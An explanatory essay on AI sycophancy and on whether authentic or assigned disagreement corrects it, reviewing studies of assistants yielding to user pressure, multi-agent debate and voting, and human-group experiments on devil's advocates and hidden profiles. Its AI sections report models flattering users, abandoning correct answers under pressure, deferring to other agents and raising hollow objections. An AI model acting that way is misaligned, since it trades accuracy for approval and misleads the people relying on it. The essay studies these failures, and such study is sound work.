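# Authentic and assigned disagreement as corrections for AI sycophancy

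## Sycophancy and the meaning of authentic disagreement in a model

Large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, tend to be sycophantic, meaning that they agree with or please people at the expense of accuracy or their own best judgment. One possible correction is to add a different model that disagrees, or a second copy of the same model with an instruction to push back, which takes little effort to set up. Psychologists have compared authentic and assigned disagreement in human groups. In the best-known experiments, Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues found that a person who really held a minority view improved a group's thinking more than a devil's advocate, a member appointed to argue against the group's preferred view. Testing whether this also holds for models requires some account of what it means for a model to disagree authentically.

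### Agreeing with users and with other models

According to *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), a popular definition of sycophancy, from Sharma and colleagues, is a model giving responses that match the user's beliefs over truthful ones. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a team lead who suspects, without evidence, that a colleague missed a deadline deliberately. The assistant first replies that a missed deadline does not establish intent, but it calls the delay deliberate after the team lead writes "I need you to take my side". The same change would have been correct if the team lead had instead produced a verified message in which the colleague admitted to it. Counting how often a model changes its answer is therefore not enough to measure sycophancy.

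Agreement can also be sycophantic when there is no fact to check. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) counts any excessive protection of the user's desired self-image as sycophancy, including vague advice when plain advice is needed and silence about a doubtful assumption in the user's question.

Models now read each other's output, and sycophancy appears there too. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) defines inter-agent sycophancy as excessive agreement with another agent, where harmony takes priority over the agent's task. (An agent here is one running copy of a model with a role in a larger system.) In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023), two agents had to count the gems in a treasure chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies.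 One agent correctly answered 595, and the other, after muddled algebra, answered 225. If the first agent had switched to 225 to match the second, that would have been inter-agent sycophancy.

### How common it is

In the most recent study of sycophancy toward users, Pulipaka and colleagues had one model play a user who kept up realistic pressure over five messages. They ran about 390 such conversations with each of eight assistants and had another model grade the transcripts. The share of conversations with a sycophantic reply ranged from 26% for Grok 4.6 to 64% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with GPT-6-Astra at 27% and Claude Fable 5.1 at 49%. The most common fault was giving way under pressure. About 94% of the failures the grader cited came after the assistant's first reply, so a one-question test would have missed them.

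These conversations are harder than ordinary ones because the team wrote two versions of each scenario and, if a test model failed either version, kept one it had failed. Rates in real use look lower. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that an automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of roughly 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026. The rate was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality, and it rose from 9% to 18% when the user pushed back.

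Sustained argument seems especially effective at eliciting sycophancy. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 assistants on 38 contested topics in Brazilian Portuguese. The median rate at which they mirrored the user's view was 50% when the user asked directly for their opinion and 79% when the user just argued one side. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 somewhat older models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5, both sides of the same moral conflicts. In 48% of cases, the models told each party that it was not in the wrong.

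Averaging these numbers would be a mistake because they measure different behaviors. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) points out that researchers have counted agreement with false claims, endorsement of the user's conduct in a quarrel, support for the user's politics, and failure to question the user's framing of a request. There is some progress within single measures. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship guidance. It also reported a marked improvement in the later Claude Sonnet 5 over Sonnet 4.6, along with slightly more discouraging or dismissive replies.

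### Debate, voting and judging

Most experiments on disagreement between models use some form of multi-agent debate. In the version that Du and colleagues introduced, it goes like this:

1. Each agent receives the question and answers it alone.
2. The program running the debate copies the other agents' answers and reasoning into each agent's input and asks for an updated response.
3. Each agent writes a new answer, which may keep or change the old one.
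4. After a fixed number of rounds, the program takes the most common final answer.

Steps 2 and 3 make up one round. In the treasure-chest case, the agent that had said 225 read its peer's working, accepted the correct number of rubies, but got the emeralds wrong and arrived at 560. One round later it accepted 595. Du and colleagues noted that the agents were rather "agreeable", and that prompts which made them more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers. Debates can also fail to reach agreement on the correct answer even though one agent had it at the start, which Yao and colleagues call disagreement collapse.

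Voting drops the rounds. Each agent answers once, alone, and the most common answer wins. This works well when the agents' errors are independent. Five agents that each have a 70% chance of getting a yes-or-no question right will then produce a correct majority about 84% of the time.

Researchers disagree about whether debate improves on voting. Du and colleagues had three copies of ChatGPT debate arithmetic problems for two rounds and got 82% right, against 69% for voting and 67% for a single copy. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, found that voting did better with five copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. Averaged over seven benchmarks, voting scored 77%, the best debate 74% and a single copy 72%. All of these models are weak by the standards of late 2026, and newer comparisons haven't settled the question. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) cites work in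 which the better method depends on how much computation both may use.

Choi and colleagues also offer an explanation for their result. In their mathematical model, an agent's belief is a tally for each possible answer, and every peer's answer adds one to the matching tally. Suppose an agent's tallies sum to *A*, with a share *p* of them on the correct answer. It hears from *n* peers who hold the same belief, so on average *np* of them give the correct answer, and the agent's expected new share is

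(*Ap* + *np*) / (*A* + *n*) = *p*.

Beliefs shift from round to round, but on average they don't move toward the truth. This result assumes that agents count answers and never weigh arguments. Debate can presumably beat voting only if agents respond more to good arguments than to bad ones.

In judging, a separate model reads the debaters' answers and arguments and picks an answer. A panel of judges can also vote. In *SLMJury* (2026), a test of small models as judges, the best panel of three was right 89.61% of the time and the best single judge 89.55%. When judges debated, their accuracy was 0.7 to 3.3 points lower than that of the strongest judge in the group. The problem was that the good judges made mostly the same mistakes. If *K* judges each err at rate ε, and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, the variance of the panel's average error is ε(1 − ε)[1 + (*K* − 1)ρ] / *K*.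 Adding judges reduces this variance when ρ = 0 but has no effect when ρ = 1.

### What could make a disagreement the model's own

Authentic dissent here means disagreement that comes from the dissenter's own view, information or objective and would exist without an instruction to disagree. Assigned dissent exists because someone told the dissenter to disagree or gave it a position to defend. The distinction is fairly clear for people but less clear for models, because several different things could count as a model's "own", and a model can have one of them without the others.

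A model's closest analogue to a human opinion is a stable prior belief, a position it gives without pressure and keeps when someone repeats or rewords the question. Researchers can look for one before a debate begins. Nogueira and colleagues ran each topic with a user who agreed with a claim, one who disagreed and one who was undecided, and credited the model with a position only if its verdict was the same all three times. Most models that seemed opinionated when asked directly failed this test once the user argued. So a lot of what looks like belief in a model may be too weak to support dissent.

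Different information is an easier condition to meet. If one copy of a model has read a contract and another has read only a summary, they may disagree about what the contract allows without being told to, even if they have identical weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how a model responds).

Models with different weights may also disagree because they learned from different data or by different methods, and one may then catch an error that the other makes. This benefit is not guaranteed. The best panel in *SLMJury* combined models from two families, Phi and Qwen, and gained almost nothing. Copies of one model also disagree because their output is partly random, and Du and colleagues relied on this for the variety in their debates. No one tells these copies to disagree, but a copy may change sides when asked again, so it would be a stretch to say that it holds a view.

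A different training objective is the most fundamental source of disagreement between models. If one developer rewards a model for user approval and another rewards a model for finding errors, the two models will tend to disagree whatever the prompt contains. Their disagreement won't necessarily be useful, though, since training could produce a model that finds fault with everything.

A persona prompt, which gives a model a character or role such as a sceptic, leaves it with the same weights, facts and trained habits as the model it criticises. An objective that appears only in a prompt produces something between assigned and authentic disagreement. If one copy is told to keep a project within budget and another to finish it quickly, they will disagree about some proposals and agree about others, without any instruction to disagree. Their objections depend on the proposal, as a real colleague's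 would. But the objective lasts only while the prompt states it, and both copies keep whatever deference they learned in training.

A model that pushes back on instruction is still doing what someone asked, so it may be just as agreeable as before, but toward whoever wrote the prompt. Such instructions can still be useful. When Pulipaka and colleagues instructed their eight assistants to put accuracy first, sycophancy fell in all of them, from 64% to 7% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and from 27% to 3% for GPT-6-Astra, though replies also became colder. But that prompt asked for accuracy, and a model can more easily satisfy a request for disagreement with empty objections. In *Advanced AI sycophancy*, the blogger Goedecke suspects that newer models already flatter clever users with objections that are easy to refute. He describes a model that suggested reordering his argument and then, in a new conversation,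 suggested the original order. This is only an anecdote, but it is consistent with a model pushing back without a stable belief.

### What an objection tells a listener

A listener can learn from the fact that someone objects and from the content of the objection. Authentic and assigned dissent differ most in what a listener can learn from the fact alone.

Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being wrong. If a devil's advocate who objects to everything objects to it, the chance of error stays at 30%, because the objection was certain whether the answer was right or wrong. The likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an objection to a wrong answer divided by the probability of an objection to a right one, is 1. If the objection instead comes from an independent critic who objects to 70% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, the likelihood ratio is 0.7/0.2 = 3.5. Multiplying the original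 odds of error, 0.3/0.7, by 3.5 gives odds of 1.5, or a 60% chance of error.

Counting cases gives the same result. Out of 100 answers, the critic objects to 21 of the 30 that are wrong and 14 of the 70 that are right, so 21 of its 35 objections are justified. Unlike the advocate, the critic is sometimes silent, and its silence is also informative. Only 9 of the 65 answers it doesn't object to are wrong, so its silence lowers the chance of error from 30% to 14%.

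Sincerity matters in this calculation only as a reason to expect more objections to wrong answers than to right ones. A critic that shares most of the first model's blind spots might object to 25% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. Its likelihood ratio would be 1.25, so its objection would raise the chance of error from 30% to only 35%, even if the objection were authentic.

Actual models are not perfect devil's advocates either. *When Roles Fail* (2026) examined models assigned to argue for or against political statements. It reports that a single contradicting fact was enough to make the charitable advocate abandon its role, while the critical advocate kept to its role 78% of the time even when the facts were against it. Even if that critic objected to every false statement, the likelihood ratio of its objections would be at most 1/0.78, or about 1.3, so an objection would still carry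 little information.

Models may give a lot of weight to objections that come without reasons. *Not Just RLHF* (2026) tested how well a dissenter protected a model from a wrong majority. A dissenter that stated only its disagreement and an answer was 80–90% as effective as one that also gave arguments, and poor arguments could be less effective than none. However, the dissenter always named the correct answer. A model this easily swayed would presumably also respond to a devil's advocate whose objection is not evidence of an error.

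Assigned dissent can be useful for its content. An advocate that always objects may still point to a real mistake, and a listener can check the argument whatever the motive behind it. Suppose the argument holds up under checking for 60% of wrong answers and 15% of right ones. An argument that holds up then has a likelihood ratio of 4, and raises a 30% chance of error to 63%. This requires an advocate able to find the flaw and a listener able to recognise it. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) reports that people assigned to dissent can struggle to find flaws because they have to argue points they don't believe, and their counterarguments come out superficial. The same paper describes an experiment by Chiang and colleagues in which a language model played devil's advocate to human teams making risk predictions. The model could improve the teams'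 decisions under the right conditions, and the teams examined the information more carefully.

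## The Berkeley experiments on true dissenters and devil's advocates

The devil's advocate was originally an office in the Catholic Church. From 1587 to 1983, whoever held it argued against each candidate for sainthood, for example by claiming that the candidate's miracles were fraudulent. Managers like assigning a devil's advocate because it seems to offer the benefits of disagreement without the bad feeling. Charlan Nemeth, a social psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, doubted for years that it worked before she tested it. She describes her two experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018).

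Her broader concern is the power of majorities. She told Schlitz in the interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that the majority on a jury's first ballot predicts the verdict almost 90% of the time. Some of this is presumably because the evidence favors one side. She thinks a majority's power comes from being unanimous, so a single dissenter can make a large difference. The experiments tested whether an appointed dissenter makes the same difference as a sincere one.

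### The injury award

Nemeth began the first experiment in 1998 with three graduate students, and published it in 2001 with Connell, Rogers and Brown. Four people sat at a table with partitions between them and communicated only by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering in a personal injury case, choosing from eight ranges that rose in steps of $75,000 from "$1 to $75,000" to "over $525,000". The researchers knew from earlier testing that people would pick low awards, and everyone's position was below $150,000.

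Each participant saw arguments that seemed to come from the other three, but the researchers had programmed all of them in advance. On the first ballot, each participant learned that two of the others agreed with her. The remaining member, person B, differed between conditions:

- With no dissent, B also wanted a low award.
- With authentic dissent, B argued for a high award, and this was supposedly B's real opinion.
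- With a devil's advocate, B made the same arguments for a high award because the experimenter had asked B to. Participants didn't know what B really thought.

Every message was preprogrammed, so no real bargaining took place. The experiment measured how individuals think when they believe they are in a group. Afterwards, each participant listed their thoughts about the case. The researchers counted these thoughts and classified each as "internal" if the participant had come up with it or "external" if it paraphrased the case material or someone else's comment. They also recorded whether the thinking favored the participant's own position or considered both sides. For instance, if nobody had mentioned that the victim might need care for decades, that thought would be internal and would support a high award.

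People who faced authentic dissent had the most internal thoughts, and they considered both sides fairly evenly. People who faced the devil's advocate did not, and they listed more thoughts supporting their own position than the first group did. Nemeth doesn't report in this account whether any participants changed the award they wanted.

Nemeth concludes that a devil's advocate "appears to do the reverse" of what people want from it, because listeners seem to convince themselves that they were right all along. This implies that appointing an advocate is worse than having no dissent, but the result she gives only compares advocates with authentic dissenters. Suppose that people listed six thoughts in favor of their own position when nobody dissented, five with a devil's advocate and three with an authentic dissenter. The advocate would then have made people slightly less one-sided, though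 the authentic dissenter would have done much better. Nemeth's account doesn't include the number for groups without dissent, which would settle this.

### Three versions of the devil's advocate

One objection to the injury experiment is that participants may have assumed that the advocate secretly agreed with them. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, dealt with this by varying what participants knew about the advocate's real view. Groups of four discussed a management problem by computer for eight rounds. The dissenter was an accomplice of the researchers and typed the same prewritten comments in every condition. What changed was how the other members understood her role:

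- an authentic dissenter, who argued her own view without being asked to
- a devil's advocate whose own view was unknown
- a devil's advocate who was known to agree with the majority
- a devil's advocate who was known to believe the position that the experimenter had asked her to argue

After the discussion, participants wrote down as many solutions to the problem as they could. The researchers counted the solutions and rated their quality.

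The clearest test compares the authentic dissenter with the advocate who believed her assigned position, because only the experimenter's request differed between them. Both had supposedly held the view from the beginning, everyone knew this, and both typed the same words. An advocate who secretly agrees with the majority differs from an authentic dissenter in both her belief and the request, so comparing those two couldn't show whether the belief or the request mattered.

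Participants produced more solutions with the authentic dissenter than with any of the devil's advocates, including the one who was asked to argue a view she held. Their solutions were also more creative, on a measure that combined number and quality. The three versions of the devil's advocate didn't differ significantly on any measure, although almost everyone had expected the advocate's real view to make a difference.

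The size of these effects is unclear. Nemeth writes that authentic dissent "won hands down", but neither her account nor the paper's abstract gives a sample size, mean or effect size. This matters most for the finding that the three advocates were equivalent, because a small experiment can easily miss a real difference. With 20 people per condition, for example, a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 0.9 standard deviations, which is large for social psychology. So the advocate's real view could have had a moderate effect that the experiment missed.

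### Why a request to disagree might weaken dissent

Nemeth proposed her explanations after seeing the results. She writes in Spirituality & Health that role-playing doesn't show the courage and conviction of authentic dissent. Listeners often can't tell how a role-player's words relate to her beliefs, and even when the words match the beliefs, listeners know that she is acting. They also treat her differently because nobody can persuade a role-player to change her position.

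Uncertainty about the advocate's beliefs can't explain the result of the sharpest comparison, because participants there knew what she believed. Nemeth told Schlitz that the power of dissent comes from the dissenter believing something very different, but this can't explain the result either, because the advocate arguing her own view also believed something very different. If the result is right, it must also matter that the dissenter speaks up without being asked.

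Conviction could account for this, and listeners wouldn't have to be irrational. Persisting for eight rounds against a majority is evidence of confidence if nobody asked you to do it. Suppose that half of dissenters are confident and half are unsure, and that 80% of the confident ones would persist to the end but only 20% of the unsure ones. A listener who sees an authentic dissenter persist should then conclude that she is confident with probability

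(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 80%.

An appointed advocate persists because it is her job, so the probability stays at 50%. A listener can draw different conclusions about two people who make identical comments.

Courage is less convincing as a separate explanation. Varol (2018), in a blog post that draws on Nemeth's work, reports that groups rated authentic dissenters and devil's advocates about equally likeable. The courage explanation presumably assumes that authentic dissenters risk being disliked, while advocates are excused because they were assigned the role. If the report is right, the role doesn't protect advocates much, and managers who appoint one to avoid bad feeling may not get even that benefit.

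The point about persuasion seems more promising. If a dissenter might change her mind, you have reason to work out what would convince her, which requires understanding her side. You have little reason to do this for someone who will keep objecting whatever you say. In *The Devil's Advocate's Advocate*, the philosopher Callard describes making a similar argument, that only people who are open about their views can learn from a conversation. She then reveals that she was playing devil's advocate and sincerely approves of the practice. Her argument is still worth considering, which is some evidence for her real view.

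Alternatively, people who know that someone has the job of presenting the other side may feel they can leave that side to her and concentrate on their own. This would produce the one-sided lists of thoughts in the injury experiment without anyone becoming more convinced of their position.

Neither experiment was designed to separate these explanations. A new experiment could do so by having an authentic dissenter announce at the start that nothing will change her mind. She should stimulate more thought than an ordinary dissenter if her apparent conviction is what matters, but less if the chance of persuading her is what matters.

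### The authentic dissenters were following a script

In both experiments the "authentic" dissent was scripted, just like the assigned dissent. A computer program supplied it in the injury case, and an accomplice typed it in the management case. The researchers varied what listeners believed about the speaker. This is a strength of the design, since better arguments or greater eloquence can't explain the results. It also means the experiments are about dissent that seems authentic.

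A true dissenter may bring other advantages. She may know facts that the majority doesn't, choose better arguments, respond to what others say and stop objecting once they have answered her. Her objection may also be evidence that an answer is wrong, if she objects to wrong answers more often than to right ones. The scripts removed these advantages, so the experiments probably understate the total benefit of real dissent.

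The experiments also can't measure how an assignment affects the person who receives it, because the advocates never had to think of an argument. Nemeth told Schlitz about a procedure that does require this. At the investment firm Finchwood Capital, staff who have already decided to buy a stock must spend several days writing a memo on why the decision is wrong, and then answer questions about it. She approves of the procedure, calling it "like a clone of authentic dissent" and about as close as a firm can get without an actual dissenter. It is still assigned dissent by the definitions used here. Her approval is consistent with her experiments only if the benefit comes from building the opposing case, which a scripted advocate doesn't do.

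A copy of a language model prompted to disagree won't necessarily fail for the same reason that the devil's advocates did. In the debate procedure of Du and colleagues, agents read each other's answers and reasoning but not each other's instructions, so a listener can't know that another agent was told to disagree unless that agent mentions it. The prompted copy is then in roughly the position of Nemeth's accomplice in the *authentic* condition, who was also following instructions that the others didn't know about. If the human result carried over exactly, hidden assigned dissent would stimulate listeners as much as authentic dissent, and revealing the assignment would weaken that effect.

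Nemeth's experiments can't show whether a speaker's sincerity affects how models respond, even when the models have information about it. They also don't show whether a model argues better for a view it holds. Researchers can test this by having AI debaters defend both chosen and assigned positions.

### More thoughts and better answers

Neither experiment measured accuracy. An award for pain and suffering has no correct value, and raters judged the quality of the solutions to the management problem, but nobody tried them out. Nemeth makes broader claims elsewhere. According to the World Economic Forum's *This is why being a troublemaker might benefit society* (2018), she wrote in an email that when dissent is authentic, "Our groups make better decisions." In *Minority Influence Theory* (2010), she likewise concludes from decades of research that people exposed to dissent make better decisions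 on balance. That may be true, but the two 2001 experiments support only her claims about how dissent affects thinking.

The difference matters for correcting sycophancy, where the aim is usually a more accurate answer. Suppose that 70 of 100 people start with the right answer, and that dissent leads 30% of those who are wrong to correct themselves and 10% of those who are right to abandon their answer. Nine people improve and seven get worse, a net gain of two. If 80 people had started with the right answer, six would improve and eight would get worse, a net loss of two. The same dissent can therefore raise or lower accuracy, depending on how many people were right at the start.

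Nemeth also claims that dissent helps even when the dissenter is wrong, writing in Spirituality & Health that it stimulates divergent thinking "regardless of the merit of the dissenting position". This is partly because a challenge breaks the majority's unanimity and frees others to say what they believe, which may be neither the majority's view nor the dissenter's. Her example is the writer Christopher Hitchens, whom the Church invited to argue against sainthood for Mother Teresa. The Church found his argument irrelevant, but Nemeth suspects it led to better scrutiny of the evidence.

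This is plausible as a claim about thinking, but the 2001 experiments don't test it, because neither compared a dissenter who was right with one who was wrong. It needs more support as a claim about decisions, since a wrong dissenter can also persuade people. She helps overall only if she frees more people from a mistaken majority than she talks out of a correct answer.

### Replications and rival findings

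Neither experiment seems to have a published direct replication. The closest work is by Smith, whose *Curriculum Vitae* lists conference papers from 2021, 2023 and 2024 comparing authentic with assigned dissent. According to the title of one 2024 paper, authentic dissent is better than a devil's advocate at inspiring divergent thinking. Smith also lists a manuscript in preparation on whether the two are equally capable of producing it. A conference title is weak evidence, but it suggests that a second laboratory has found an effect in the same direction as Nemeth's.

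Other researchers have a higher opinion of devil's advocates than Nemeth does. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite a 1990 review by Schwenk, which found that people made better judgments when exposed to a devil's advocate. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, report that earlier research favored both devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry, in which someone also offers a counterproposal, over approaches without conflict. McIntyre, Hales and Moon (2026), in *Who Plays Devil's Advocate?*, still assume that devil's advocacy improves group decisions, although their own studies, with 1,481 people, developed a questionnaire about who tends to dissent.

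These findings are compatible with Nemeth's data because they compare a devil's advocate with no dissent, while her main results compare a devil's advocate with authentic dissent. An advocate could easily be better than no dissenter and worse than a sincere one. The findings do conflict with her stronger conclusion that the technique fails to stimulate the kind of thinking that leads to good decisions. Schwenk's review seems like the better evidence on that point, since it covers many experiments and concerns the quality of judgments.

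Scripted dissenters can't show how people who really disagree behave in a discussion. Two studies instead used three-person groups formed according to members' existing preferences: *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), with 201 employees and managers, and *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, by Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey.

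## Human groups that already disagree and groups given a devil's advocate

Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey compared real disagreement with devil's advocacy in *Productive conflict in group decision making*. They asked 201 participants from businesses and public organizations which option they preferred in a decision, then used the answers to form 67 groups of three. In like-minded groups all three members preferred the same option, and in divided groups one member disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind used a devil's advocate and others didn't, which made four conditions of about 17 groups each if the split was even.

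*Biased Information Search in Homogeneous Groups* (Kerschreiter, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, 2008) describes how the researchers measured what the groups chose to read. A group works on a problem, such as whether to invest in country A or country B, and makes a preliminary choice. The researchers then offer it more material, such as expert evaluations, with a summary of each item that shows which side it supports. A group has a confirmation bias if it mostly requests items supporting its own choice. This bias is strong in like-minded groups. In an experiment from 2000, their requests were even more one-sided than their members' individual requests would predict, while divided groups' requests were less one-sided than predicted.

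Frey and Schulz-Hardt (2001) report in *Confirmation bias in group information seeking and its implications for decision making* that a devil's advocate reduces confirmation bias in a group's search for information, but by less than real disagreement does. Nemeth's view of devil's advocates is more negative, since she thinks they tend to have the opposite of the intended effect.

### Why confidence matters

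The 2002 study identified confidence as an important mediator, meaning that disagreement has its effect by changing how confident people are. Presumably, people become less sure they are right when a colleague disagrees, and so have more reason to read the other side. An appointed advocate gives them less reason for doubt, because she would have objected anyway.

Kerschreiter and colleagues later varied confidence directly, in 32 like-minded groups of students who had to decide whether German students should finish college a year earlier. In some groups, students first wrote why they were especially qualified to judge this, and in the others they wrote why it would be difficult for them. The first set of groups then rated their confidence in their decision at 8.7 out of 10 on average, and the second set at 7.4. Each group could request articles from a list of ten, five on each side. Half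 of the groups expected to write an essay justifying their decision, and half expected a written debate in which they would have to refute counterarguments.

The confident groups asked for about three supporting articles and fewer than one opposing article, whichever task they expected. The less confident groups did much the same if they expected to write an essay. If they expected a debate, they asked for 1.9 supporting and 2.1 opposing articles on average.

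A little doubt wasn't enough to make groups read the other side, but it made them willing to when they had a use for it, such as preparing for a debate. Expecting a debate is fairly similar to expecting a devil's advocate. If the similarity holds, an advocate will do little for a group that is already certain and more for one whose members have some doubts.

### Choosing a pilot

The material a group reads is only indirect evidence of how well it decides. To measure accuracy, researchers need a task with a right answer that isn't too easy to find. Psychologists often use a hidden profile, in which each member knows some facts that the others don't, and the best option looks best only when the group puts them together. Groups are bad at this. In Stasser and Titus's original 1985 experiment, 83% of groups chose the best option when every member had all the facts, but only 18% did when the facts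 were spread among them.

Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, used this design to test real disagreement. Students acted as a committee of three that had to hire a long-distance pilot for an airline. There were four candidates with ten facts about each, for example that a candidate could concentrate for long periods or had a reputation as a know-it-all. Candidate C was the best, but the researchers gave each member only six facts per candidate:

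| Candidate | All ten facts | The six facts each member saw |
|---|---|---|
| C | 7 good, 3 bad | 3 good, 3 bad |
| A, B and D (each) | 4 good, 6 bad | 4 good, 2 bad |

Everyone saw all the good facts about A, B and D, while each bad fact about them went to only one member. Everyone also saw all three bad facts about C but only one good one, and each of the other six good facts went to only one member. C therefore looked like the worst candidate to each member alone, although the group's combined facts showed that C was the best. In pretests, 87% of students who saw all the facts chose C, compared with 11% of those who saw one member's share.

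The students memorized their facts, wrote down which candidate they preferred and handed back the sheets. The experimenters then used these preferences to form the groups. They told each group that one candidate was clearly the best, that members had different information, and that the decision had to be unanimous.

All 19 groups whose members had seen every fact chose C. With a hidden profile, the results depended on what members had preferred beforehand:

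- If all three preferred the same wrong candidate, 2 of 28 groups (7%) chose C.
- If they disagreed but nobody preferred C, 12 of 46 groups (26%) chose C.
- If they disagreed and one member preferred C, 26 of 42 groups (62%) chose C.

The middle result supports Nemeth's claim that dissent can help even when the dissenter is wrong, which her own 2001 experiments didn't test. It also shows that discussion can lead a group to an option that no member preferred at the start. A vote beforehand could not have chosen C in any of those 46 groups, because nobody preferred it.

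However, the evidence for this result is thin. The difference between 7% and 26% is only just significant (*p* = 0.044) and would not have been if one more like-minded group had found the answer. In their 1985 experiment, Stasser and Titus tried to create disagreement in some groups by giving members conflicting facts, but these groups did no better than the others (12% against 24%). Schulz-Hardt and colleagues point out that at most 15 of the 57 groups in that experiment ended up with the preferences the facts were supposed to produce, so it may have been a weak test.

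The evidence that a dissenter who is right helps is stronger (*p* = 0.001), and the benefit is larger, at 36 percentage points compared with 19. These dissenters couldn't prove their case from what they knew, since each had seen only three good and three bad facts about C. Their groups still did much better than the 33% or less that Schulz-Hardt and colleagues would have expected if groups had followed the majority or chosen in proportion to initial support.

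How much the members disagreed didn't seem to matter. Groups with one dissenter against two chose C 20 times out of 46, and groups with three different preferences did so 18 times out of 42. Brodbeck, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2001) had seemed to find otherwise in *The dissemination of critical, unshared information in decision-making groups*, where half of the groups with three different preferences found the best candidate, but only 5% of those with a single dissenter did. But that study had only three candidates, so every group with three different preferences included someone who already preferred the best one.

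### How disagreement changed the discussion

Schulz-Hardt and colleagues recorded the discussions on video and counted how often members mentioned each fact. Divided groups talked for 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 for like-minded groups. Divided groups also brought up more of the facts, 71% compared with 54%, and repeated each one more than twice as often. One like-minded group mentioned no facts at all, because its members compared preferences, found that they agreed and stopped. Divided groups were also less biased toward repeating facts that everyone already knew or that supported the speaker's own preference, but this difference was smaller.

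The researchers combined discussion time, facts mentioned and repetition into a measure of discussion intensity, and proposed that disagreement worked in three steps:

1. Disagreement makes the discussion more intense.
2. In a more intense discussion, members say more about every candidate, including C.
3. The more they say about C, the more likely they are to notice that C is the best.

They tested this with regressions. If disagreement helps only because groups talk more about C, then its effect should disappear once the regression includes the amount of talk about C. In the comparison between like-minded groups and divided groups in which nobody preferred C, the effect nearly disappeared, with the standardized coefficient for disagreement falling from 0.24 to 0.06. To test the first two steps, they measured intensity using only the discussion of A, B and D, because talk about C would otherwise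 have counted in both the intensity measure and the outcome. Adding intensity to the regression removed the effect of disagreement on talk about C.

Groups with a dissenter who preferred C had discussions about as intense as those of other divided groups, but they mentioned 77% of the facts about C instead of 58%, because someone was arguing for C.

In this analysis, the researchers didn't control how much each group talked about C, and a group already leaning towards C would naturally talk about it more. So some of the correlation may come from the leaning affecting the discussion, rather than the discussion affecting the decision. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues also cite hidden-profile studies in which more intense discussion did not lead to better decisions, and suspect that discussion has to become less biased too.

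Other evidence on this point is mixed. Nicholson et al. cite a meta-analysis of 65 hidden-profile studies in which groups that pooled more of their unique facts made better decisions, with a large correlation of 0.56. But *How to Improve Decision Making in Small Groups* (Klocke, 2007) found that decision quality correlated with how individual members judged the facts, not with how the group exchanged them. In that experiment, disagreement made members argue more one-sidedly for their own preferences but judge facts more fairly. It improved decisions only in groups not trained to avoid these biases. Groups probably need to both share facts and judge them fairly, since a fact can't change anyone's mind if it is never mentioned or if everyone dismisses it.

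### What real dissenters bring with them

Nemeth gave sincere dissenters and devil's advocates the same script. The pilot study did not have this control. Its dissenters really preferred another candidate, so they could choose which facts to bring up, answer objections and change their minds. The effect of disagreement in this study therefore combines the effects of all these things.

The experimenters also couldn't randomly assign people to prefer C, so they selected as dissenters the few who preferred C despite seeing facts that made C look worst. These dissenters may have been better judges of candidates or more persuasive, which may explain some of the 62%. The experimenters also had instructions to form like-minded groups whenever possible, because such groups rarely came about by chance.

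Every hidden-profile group contained one person with each of the three sets of facts, so divided and like-minded groups all had the same 40 facts to work with. Divided groups did better because of how they used these facts. The dissenters didn't know more than anyone else, which rules out an obvious explanation for their value here.

If the aim is to choose committee members, the combined effect of a dissenter's sincerity, judgment and arguments is arguably the right thing to measure, since nobody can recruit her sincerity without the other two. The pilot study shows that real disagreement improves accuracy compared with agreement, but it had no devil's advocates, so it can't show that an appointed dissenter would have done worse.

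### The case for appointing an advocate

Many experiments have found that appointed dissent improves decisions. Most come from research on business strategy and compare three methods: devil's advocacy; dialectical inquiry, which adds a rival plan; and consensus, in which the group talks until it agrees. Schweiger et al. compared all three in a laboratory study in 1986. Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989) did so again with fast-rising middle managers and followed the groups over time. Groups that used either form of appointed dissent made significantly better decisions than consensus groups, and their members reported re-examining their own assumptions more. Schwenk's 1990 review of the research on devil's advocacy and the 1995 paper by Valacich and Schwenk reach similar conclusions.

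The comparison groups in this research had no real dissenter, so the results show only that a devil's advocate is better than no conflict. It is also unclear whether the dissent itself produced the benefit. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues note that these techniques impose a structure on the discussion, and that structure might help regardless of what the advocate says.

Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) also point out in *Information Sampling and Group Decision Making* that the typical experiment on devil's advocacy gave every member the same information. An advocate might help each person make better use of what they already knew, which they could have done alone with a written list of objections. That wouldn't show that advocates help groups combine what different members know, which is usually the reason for having a group.

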